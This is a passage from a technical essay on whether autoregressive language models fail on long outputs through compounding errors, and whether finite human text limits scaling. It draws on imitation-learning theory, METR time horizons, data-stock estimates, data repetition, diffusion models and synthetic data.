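Errors are surely more likely at some tokens than at others. Many tokens are almost certain in advance, and others have several acceptable alternatives, such as synonyms in a proof. Suppose that only one token in 100 can ruin the answer, and that the model gets each of these wrong with probability 0.01. A 1,000-token answer then contains ten risky tokens and succeeds about 90% of the time.

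Repair makes an even bigger difference. If a model makes an error with probability 0.01 at each token, but corrects an outstanding error with probability 0.1 at each later one, the chance that the text is right at any given point levels off at

0.1 / (0.01 + 0.1) ≈ 91%

however long the text becomes. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and asks whether systems that check their work behave as it assumes. If a model of recoverable errors fits them better, the formula is simply the wrong description.

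Chains of thought also change what counts as an error. If a model writes a wrong line, then "that can't be right", it can still reach the right answer, in which case the wrong line did not take the text outside the correct set. Published proofs rarely contain such corrections, so training on them probably gives a model little practice at correcting itself.

### Bounds from imitation learning

Next-token prediction is a form of imitation learning, in which a learner copies recorded behaviour. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a well-known bound for such learners in 2010. Suppose that a task has T steps, that each wrong step costs at most 1, and that the learner errs with probability ε in situations like those in its training data. Its total cost then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most

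T²ε

Errors grow with the square of the task's length when the learner can't recover from a mistake. A car that drifts off the road reaches positions that no good driver demonstrated, so one early mistake can spoil every remaining step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a learner that never recovers takes about five wrong steps on average, while one that recovers immediately takes 0.1. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the first average but only doubles the second.

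Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that training with the log loss, as language models do, can avoid this quadratic growth. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they bounded the learner's shortfall in reward by a constant times

R × log|Π| / m

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies (ways of acting) that the learner chooses among, and m is the number of complete demonstrations. The length T doesn't appear. If the only reward is one point for a correct final answer, a longer task needs no more demonstrations. If every step earns a reward, R grows with T and the bound grows linearly.

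This works because, by the chain rule, the losses on separate tokens add up to the loss on the complete text. If that total is small, mistakes are unlikely anywhere in the text. Longer demonstrations also contain more steps to learn from. The error rate per step can therefore fall as texts get longer, whereas LeCun's formula assumes it is fixed.

The theorem assumes that the learner can match the demonstrator exactly and that the number of policies doesn't grow with length. Human writing is also partly random, which slows the improvement from about 1/m to 1/√m. Real models only approximate human writers, and in 2025 Dhruv Rohatgi, Foster and colleagues showed that next-token prediction can again amplify errors with length when the learner cannot match its source. So failure on long texts is neither inevitable nor ruled out in theory.

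### Exposure bias and scheduled sampling

Researchers working on translation and image captions encountered the same problem around 2015 and called it exposure bias, because teacher forcing exposes a network only to correct contexts. Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, in which the network receives the true previous word early in training, then increasingly receives its own predictions instead. This trains the network to continue from text that contains its own mistakes.

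Scheduled sampling improved captions, but Ferenc Huszár soon pointed out a flaw. Suppose the true sentence is "She drank tea" and the network's own word, "ate", replaces "drank". The training target for the next word is still "tea", so the network learns to write "She ate tea". Even with unlimited data, scheduled sampling may not produce the right probabilities, while ordinary next-token prediction does.

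In 2015, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a network on scores for whole sequences it had generated. Current reasoning models use this idea on a far larger scale. Tianxing He and colleagues later tested how much exposure bias harms language models. They found only a small difference between continuations of real text and continuations of the model's own text, and the models could often recover from a corrupted opening. These tests used fluent prose, where small slips hardly matter, so they were easier than a test of exact calculation would be.

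### When earlier mistakes cause new ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must come from mistakes in carrying out the steps.

Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

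To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. So errors are not independent, and in this case the dependence makes accuracy fall faster than LeCun's formula implies. This is a harmful effect of in-context learning, since a transcript full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more of them.

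Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training directed the models toward the correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked out each new turn more independently. Deleting old turns also helped ordinary models, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

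Reasoning also let models do much longer calculations within a single turn. The researchers measured how many additions each model could complete with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning completed no more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at each addition, an error rate of about 0.01% per addition would explain its result. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test is not the hardest possible one for sequential work because the additions can in principle be done in parallel.

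LeCun's formula also gives a reason for optimism when solved for length. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln s / ln p

For a 50% success rate, the feasible task length H is 69 steps when the per-step accuracy p is 99%, and 693 steps when p is 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer. This is one way a small fall in loss could produce a large gain in useful work.

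### Do agents have a half-life?

METR measures an agent's ability to do longer work by its time horizon, which is how long a person would need for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. The time horizon would then be a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

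Under the model, tasks with an 80% success rate would be about a third as long as those with a 50% rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise, and took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper, reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across models. It also describes newer models as much better than a 2023 version of GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

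In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a formula that lets the risk change:

P(success at length t) = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

where λ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the risk is constant, and if κ is below 1, it falls with length. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. These are the success rates the formula gives when the 50% horizon is the same in each case:

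| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant risk (κ = 1) | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37, as for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 because of the refit. Hamilton read the falling risk as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work. But the risk could also appear to fall because some tasks are riskier than others, as Ord had mentioned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry a 90% risk. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and (0.9² + 0.1²) / 2 = 41% of two-hour tasks. If every task carried a 50% risk per hour, it would complete only 25% of two-hour tasks, so the overall risk appears to fall even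 though it stays constant within each task.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves like Hamilton's can't distinguish these explanations. Repeated attempts at the same task help distinguish them, because a model tends to fail an unusually hard task every time. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, and some evidence that it rises for several of the strongest models. These conclusions assume that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than those of a short one.

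Zhao's own experiments showed that this assumption can fail. Two open reasoning models were given lists of numbers and had to do a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. Qwen3-8B got all 24 steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 runs when they began a 48-step chain. In a later experiment with the same model, most of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. When the researcher gave the correct value after step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the failure rate returned to about that of a short task.

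So the error rate depends on the task and its length, and no single e describes a model. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and similarly found that an extra minute of human work does not always add the same risk. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then climbs steadily. Dividing long work into pieces and checking each result helps. *LEAD* (2026) argues that stable long calculations require such division, because larger models make fewer errors per step but still accumulate them.

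The tasks that models can complete have quickly grown longer. METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update shows models such as GPT-6 Astra completing tasks that take a person about a working week, though models still fall short of people on work that needs judgement. A 40-hour week is about 40 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon in early 2025. This ratio is rough because the tasks have changed, but the progress is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on the length of autoregressive output.

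Less is known about very high reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Ord notes that Hamilton's formula gives a 99% horizon about a twentieth as long as METR's curve implies, and we can't tell from the data which is right. LeCun's concern therefore remains reasonable for long work that nobody checks.

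### A planning task that teacher forcing spoils

In 2024, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan introduced a path-finding task that clearly illustrates the objection about training. The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several separate arms leading out from a centre. The prompt lists the graph's connections in random order and gives the centre as the start and the end of one arm as the goal. The model has to write the path between them.

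Take a star with two arms: 5–12–8–31 and 5–40–7–22. The start is 5, the goal is 31, and the right answer is 5, 12, 8, 31. A person would probably trace the path backwards from 31 to 8 and then to 12. These are the three choices that training covers after the start:

| Token to predict | True path so far | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | Trace the connections back from 31 |
| 8 | 5, 12 | Find what follows 12 |
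| 31 | 5, 12, 8 | Find what follows 8 |

Teacher forcing shows the network the 12 before it has to predict the 8. The network quickly learns to predict each later token by looking up a single connection. The loss on those tokens falls to almost zero, so training on them no longer helps the network learn to plan. Only the first choice still requires planning, and the correct answer alone gives the network almost no guidance about the several lookups needed to find it.

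Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks never learned to choose the right arm. With five arms, they picked it about 20% of the time, then had no difficulty following the arm they chose. Accumulated error can't explain this, because the mistake came at the first step. A difference between the training and test graphs can't explain it either, because both came from the same source.

A perfect predictor would make the right first choice, so the chain rule still holds. The networks failed because ordinary training didn't find the solution that scores best on its own objective. When the researchers reversed the answers so that the path began at the goal, every step became a simple lookup and the networks learned the task. Arvid Frydenlund later found variations of the task that ordinary next-token training could solve, so the failure also depends on how the task presents its data.

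A model gets more help from ordinary text than from these graphs, because writers repeat themselves, announce their plans and explain their choices. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku often considered possible rhymes before it began a line of verse. When they changed the planned word inside the network, the model wrote a different line that led up to the new word. So a model that writes one token at a time can plan ahead, though Claude's post-training makes it hard to know where this ability came from.

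### Long multiplication and written steps

Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested multi-step reasoning in 2023 with multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on many examples, and it did well on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Models were more often right when parts of the calculation had appeared in training, which suggests that they matched familiar pieces instead of applying a general procedure.

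Dziri and colleagues also proved that accuracy falls exponentially as problems grow, assuming, like LeCun, that errors at each step are hard to undo. Their experimental results are more worrying than the proof, because the fine-tuning data included worked solutions as well as bare answers. But in 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained the much smaller GPT-2 on written calculations and then gradually removed the steps. The model learned to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing the steps. The training data and the order in which it was presented apparently mattered more than the architecture.

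In 2023, Eran Malach proved that next-token predictors can learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, provided that the training text includes suitable intermediate steps. The result holds even for very simple predictors made of linear functions, and it gives a general reason to expect written steps to help.

Parity, the task of saying whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones, shows why this works. Changing any one bit reverses the answer, so knowing only some of the bits doesn't help, and researchers believe that neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn the task directly. It becomes easy when the model writes a running answer after each bit. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the running answers are 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means odd, and each depends only on the previous answer and the next bit.

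This also answers LeCun's complaint in the 2024 interview that a model uses the same amount of computation on every token however hard the question is. A model can do more computation by writing more tokens. But Malach's condition is hard to meet, because web pages often give a question and its answer without the steps, and the theorem doesn't provide a source for them.

### What reinforcement learning adds

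Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues studied training text in which only some solutions include the steps in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025). They trained networks on lists of bits, each followed by either the parity alone or the running parity after each bit. With 50 bits and a quarter of the solutions written in full, a transformer trained on over 12 million examples still did no better than guessing when it always chose the most likely token.

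The network had in fact learned the procedure. When it drew tokens at random from its own probabilities, it wrote a full solution a quarter of the time and got those right. The rest of the time it gave a short answer and guessed, for a total accuracy of

25% + 75% × 1/2 = 62.5%

Always choosing the most likely token hid this skill. Let p be the share of full solutions. The first token of a full solution is the first bit, and a bare answer matches that bit half the time. After that bit, stopping therefore has weight (1 − p)/2 and continuing has weight p. Stopping is more likely whenever p is below 1/3, the threshold the researchers found in both their experiments and their proof.

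Reinforcement learning fixed the problem almost immediately. In the simplest version, the network generates answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on them by next-token prediction. Full solutions are always right and bare guesses are right half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a full solution. If a quarter of the answers are full solutions at the start, one round raises the share to 40%, which is above the threshold. If only one in a thousand are, it takes nine rounds to pass the threshold.

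In this example, the model learns the skill through prediction, and reinforcement learning makes the model use it. The researchers saw the same pattern in multiplication with GPT-2 and in math problems with Llama 3 8B. But the argument holds only if the training text contains at least some full solutions. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can only bring out skills the model already has, or that the web contains demonstrations of every skill.

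### A proof about longer passages

Cao and Vempala (2025) ask in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* whether a model trained to predict one token at a time also gets whole passages right. They imagine a test, applied to the opening of a real text and the k tokens that follow, for distinguishing the model's continuation from the true one. The test might check grammar, or whether each line of a calculation follows from the last.

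Suppose that a test flags the model's continuations more often than real ones, by a margin a. Making the flagged continuations less probable would then lower the model's loss by at least

a² / 4k

per token, in natural-log units. If a slightly larger network can't lower the loss by that much, no such test of limited size exists. Training never needs to know what the test was. With k = 100 and a = 0.1, the reduction is only 0.000025, so a barely visible change in loss can correspond to a clear flaw in longer passages.

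Cao and Vempala prove that recurrent networks can reach this point, with a size that grows only polynomially in k and doesn't depend on the length of the document. This is a good answer to the claim that learning one token at a time can never capture long-range structure, but it is less useful as a guarantee for real systems. The proof assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each size of network, and the path-finding task shows that it doesn't always do so. The bound on running time grows at least exponentially in k. Each test also starts from a real opening, so the result doesn't cover a model that has been building on its own text for many pages.

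Better training can't remove every limit either, because some text is easy to write but infeasible to predict. Yudkowsky's hash is one example, and Cao and Vempala give another, a very large number followed by its prime factors.

### Predicting further ahead

One remedy for shortcuts is to make the network predict several tokens at once. In the path-finding example, a network at the start would have to predict 12, 8 and 31 together, before teacher forcing reveals any of them. In 2024, Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta tested multi-token prediction on language models by adding a separate output for each of the next four tokens. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than a comparable next-token model. The benefit grew with model size, and small models sometimes did worse.

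*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. That state has to contain the information needed for later predictions, so planning information can spread back to earlier positions. On the star-shaped graphs, this method solved nearly every problem at all three sizes tested, while multi-token prediction did not.

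The paper also used Countdown puzzles, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. From 90, 8, 20 and 50, for example, it can reach 24 with 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. Models often wrote valid equations until the last one, then wrote a false equation that ended in the target. These results compare the methods on puzzles and on ordinary language, where the models had 1.3 billion parameters:

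| Training method | Countdown puzzles solved | Average score on language tests | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 33.1% | 58.8 | 10.52 |
| Multi-token prediction | 57.3% | 58.7 | 11.00 |
| Next-latent prediction | 58.7% | 59.2 | 10.88 |

Both methods looked eight steps ahead on the puzzles and two on language. They helped a great deal on the puzzles, but on language the gains were tiny or absent, and next-token predictions got slightly worse. Most tokens in ordinary text probably don't depend on a hidden plan. The clearer practical benefit of next-latent prediction was speed. It generated text up to 3.3 times as fast by drafting several tokens and checking them together.

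Both remedies keep the method general, because they use the same unlabelled text and contain no knowledge about graphs, arithmetic or language. Next-latent prediction adds a prior that a compact summary of the past should be enough to predict the future, but this applies to almost any sequence. Its advantage has not yet been shown to grow with computation, as the bitter lesson requires, and 1.3 billion parameters is small by current standards. Multi-token prediction has been used in a much larger model, DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained to predict one extra token at each position. Diffusion language models depart more from the usual method, because they can fill in many positions in parallel instead of writing strictly from left to right.

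## Can the method keep scaling when human text is finite?

The standard method and the variants described above learn from text that people wrote. Computing power can grow for as long as companies build more chips and data centres, but the supply of human text is limited. A method that needs both may therefore stop improving when the text runs out, even if more computing power is available.

The Chinchilla formula quantifies this objection. Its data term, B / D^β, depends only on the number of training tokens, so a larger model can't reduce it. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.13, of which 0.05 comes from the model's limited size and 0.08 from its 15 trillion training tokens. An infinitely large model trained once on the same text would still have the 0.08. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that each year the supply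 of web text grows by about 3% and the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold.

### A fuel that runs out

Sutton thinks this limit could lead to another case of the bitter lesson, in which a method that relies on human knowledge loses to one that doesn't. He told Patel in 2025 that language models use massive computation and scale with it "up to the limits of the Internet", but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience, by trying things and observing the results, to get more data and overtake them.

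Sutskever had reached a similar conclusion about the supply of text. He warned of "peak data" in a 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*. In a transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he calls data "the fossil fuel of AI" and predicts that pretraining as we know it will end.

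In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel uses the comparison with fossil fuels to argue that a fuel that runs out can still be a necessary stage. Nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. His example from AI is AlphaGo, which learned first from human games and became better at Go than any person. AlphaZero later learned without human games and became better still, but this didn't make AlphaGo a dead end. In the same way, pretraining on human text can serve as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

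Sutton had answered this in the interview by saying that it is always possible to start with human knowledge and add a scalable method later, but that in practice researchers get locked into the first approach. The evidence since 2024 mostly contradicts his claim about researchers, because the leading companies quickly added large-scale reinforcement learning to their base models. AlphaZero also had an advantage that most learners lack, since the rules of Go gave it a perfect simulator in which to play millions of games. Nobody has such a simulator for medicine or law.

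Patel concedes much to Sutton, including that relying on human data that can run out is a real gap. He adds that people also build the exercises used in reinforcement learning, so human effort remains a bottleneck after pretraining.

### How much text is there?

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with some 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They also estimated some other stocks, converting images and video into an equivalent amount of text:

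| Source | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, the archive behind most open training sets | 130 |
| Indexed web | 510 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms and messages | 3,100 |
| Images | 300 |
| Video | 1,350 |

Much of the web isn't worth training on, and developers can use the rest more than once. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10–40% of the text is good enough and that repetition makes it worth three to five times its size. Taking values near the middle of both ranges gives

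510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 400 trillion

which is their effective stock. Only about 100 trillion of these tokens are distinct, so repetition can't be counted again later as a way to stretch the supply.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 400 trillion tokens would have 20 trillion parameters, and training it would take

6 × (2 × 10¹³) × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ operations

A stock of 300 trillion tokens would put the ceiling at 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, so the ceiling isn't very sensitive to the exact size of the stock. Because developers increase parameters and tokens together, 100 times as much computation needs only 10 times as much text. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the frontier estimate mentioned earlier, needs about 41 trillion tokens, and a run 100 times larger would use up the whole effective stock.

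The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues used this trend and a forecast of available computation to estimate that a model would use the full stock of human text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Training smaller models on more text, as many developers do, would bring the date forward by about a year.

New human writing won't delay the shortage of text much. If companies hired 10 million people to write 40 words a minute for eight hours every day, they would get about 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Using private messages and closed platforms could delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but training on them would gravely violate users' privacy.

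### The forecast at the end of 2026

The forecast period has begun, and reported training sets are well below the trend. If they had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, they would now contain about 86 trillion. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a new family of open models, describes training on up to 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic (written by other models). That leaves about 12 trillion human-written tokens, fewer than Llama 3.1 used.

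Open developers have less computation than the leading companies, which don't publish how much they use. McCandlish said that most Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, that implies at most about 18 trillion training tokens for each of those models, though a small model can be trained on many more. It is therefore unlikely that any company has trained on all the usable public text.

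If only about 2% of the web is worth keeping, as the strict filters behind DCLM-Baseline imply, the indexed web contains roughly 10 trillion good tokens, fewer than Meta used in 2024. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raw text is abundant but high-quality data are already the bottleneck, especially in mathematics, code and less common languages. The shortage begins at different times in different subjects, and in some it began years ago.

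Sutskever's prediction has held up less well so far, since the loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic kept falling through 2026. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his refined view that an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, was giving way to another age of research. That view is consistent with the recent gains from better algorithms, some of which help models learn more from the same text.

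### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to use more computation without more text is to train on the same text for several passes, called epochs. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. Their largest model, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

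They fitted a formula for the effective amount of data D′, the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra epochs, and R*, about 15, sets how fast repetition loses its value.

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | U |
| 4 | 4U | 3.7U |
| 16 | 16U | 10.5U |
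| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16U |

Training for four epochs on the same text works almost as well as training once on four times as much new text, but no number of epochs can match more than 16 times the original text. Even that limit is optimistic, because the formula assumes that extra epochs never do harm. In practice, a model eventually starts to memorise its training text, and its predictions on new text get worse. This is called overfitting, and it happened in some of the researchers' own runs.

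Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for overfitting that grows with the number of extra epochs and with the number of parameters per distinct token. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the 2023 formula gives a model with 950 million parameters trained for 7 epochs, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. The new formula gives a larger model trained for fewer epochs (2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs), which reached a lower perplexity of 17.7.

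The most detailed measurements are from September 2026. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about

2.7 × (tokens processed per parameter)^0.24

epochs, which is between five and six at 20 tokens per parameter and between ten and eleven at 300. How developers repeat the text also matters. Replaying one part of the corpus several times before moving to the next was much worse than going through the whole corpus each time.

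Their results also demonstrate the objection most clearly. With 500 million distinct tokens, the predicted loss was lowest for a model with 164 million parameters after 5.3 epochs. Within the range they tested, using more computation for either a larger model or more epochs raised the predicted loss. Finite text therefore stops the method from scaling when the recipe is fixed. But they kept the recipe fixed on purpose, and other researchers have shown that changing it moves the limit.

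### Stronger regularisation and many models

Regularisation means discouraging a network from fitting its training data too closely. The usual form in pretraining is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if updates from the data keep enlarging it. Developers have mostly left the strength of weight decay at 0.1, a value from the time of GPT-3.

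Kim and colleagues asked what is possible with a fixed amount of text and no limit on computation. They used 200 million tokens of web text and tuned the number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight decay for each model size. The best weight decay for their larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With this stronger weight decay, models kept improving as they got larger instead of overfitting.

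They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. Models that start from different random weights tend to learn different patterns. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

| Recipe | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best model | 3.75 |
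| Strong weight decay, estimated limit for ever larger models | 3.43 |
| Ensembles, estimated limit for ever more and larger models | 3.17 |

Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the last figure. That estimate depends on extending fitted curves to infinity twice. The best ensemble they actually trained, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The usual recipe already included repeating the text, so these gains are in addition to any from repetition.

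Ensembles take a lot of computation to run, so the researchers had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single new model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage at an eighth of the size. In a more practical test, they continued training Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained in the standard way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

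If a fivefold saving held for frontier models, it would raise the limit on useful computation about 25-fold, to around 10³⁰ operations. This is a guess, because the experiments pretrained models on at most 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of Llama 3.1's training set. The results are still good evidence that ordinary next-token training wastes much of its text, which hardly mattered while text was plentiful.

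### Diffusion language models

Some researchers have proposed replacing next-token prediction with masked diffusion when text is scarce. A masked diffusion language model learns by predicting hidden tokens, as BERT does, except that the share of hidden tokens varies at random from almost none to all. To generate text, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps. Each training epoch hides different tokens, so the same passage gives the model a new prediction task each time.

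Earlier studies found that diffusion models need up to 16 times as much computation as next-token predictors to reach the same loss in a single epoch. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million tokens for up to 800 epochs. The next-token models were ahead at first, then overfitted. With 100 million tokens, they did best after 50 epochs, while the diffusion models did best after 500. The fitted value of R*, which is higher when repeated data stays useful for longer, was about 500 for diffusion and 15 for next-token prediction.

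Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover in larger models. A diffusion model trained on 500 million distinct tokens performed about as well as a next-token model trained on 1.5 billion. They also trained a diffusion model and a next-token model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, and the diffusion model scored higher on coding tests.

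But both studies trained their next-token models with settings now known to be poor for repeated text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens and models of 257 million parameters:

| Loss on new text | Weight decay of 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

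With strong weight decay, the advantage of diffusion disappears. The next-token model's loss is then slightly lower, but this gap means little because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound on the diffusion model's loss. Randomly hiding tokens does help somewhat on its own. When Xu and colleagues also trained next-token models to predict from passages with some of the earlier tokens hidden, the models improved about as much as they would have with 1.3 times as much text. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) similarly reports that training with a next-token loss on partly hidden input worked almost exactly as well as full diffusion.

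The question isn't quite settled, because Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to next-token models helped but didn't close the gap. Later evidence suggests that developers can get most of the benefit without changing the next-token objective. But these experiments are very small, and nobody has published a fair comparison at the scale of trillions of tokens.

### Rewritten and synthetic text

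The methods so far get more from a fixed amount of text, but developers can also use one model to write training text for another. *BeyondWeb* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this: a large model can write new material from its own knowledge, such as textbook chapters, or a small model can rewrite existing web pages as clear explanations or questions with answers. Rewriting takes less computation and covers more subjects, since the facts come from the pages rather than the model.

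Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares rewritten text, invented textbooks and ordinary web text over more than 1,000 training runs. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text, but a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast when the data budget was large. Mixtures with invented textbooks did less well and showed some signs of degradation. Training evidently still depended heavily on human text.

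Synthetic text is now a normal part of pretraining. OpenAI named it as a key innovation in GPT-5, according to *BeyondWeb*, and Anthropic makes it too, as Kaplan's essay mentions. Neither company has published how much it uses, but open reports give more detail. In *K2-Horizon*, nearly 17% of the corpus consists of worked solutions to problems, which include the intermediate reasoning steps that many web pages leave out. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian company Yandex, describes a mixture of natural text, altered web pages, and tasks and solutions generated from scratch.

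The main difficulty with synthetic text seems to be keeping it varied. The K2-Horizon developers warn that at the scale of trillions of tokens, it easily falls into a few repetitive patterns. They kept unverified solutions in their data because strict checking would have made it less diverse. They also found that synthetic exercises helped small models quickly and then stopped helping, while web text became more useful as models grew. If this holds at larger scale, synthetic text would be a weaker substitute for human text in the models that need the most text.

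### Model collapse

The best-known warning about synthetic text is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of the training text, and the next generation was trained on these continuations. After several rounds with no original text, perplexity had risen by 20 to 28 points. The fifth-generation model continued a passage about church architecture with text about translation into more than 100 languages.

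Rare things disappear first. Suppose that one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain bird, and that each generation writes 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

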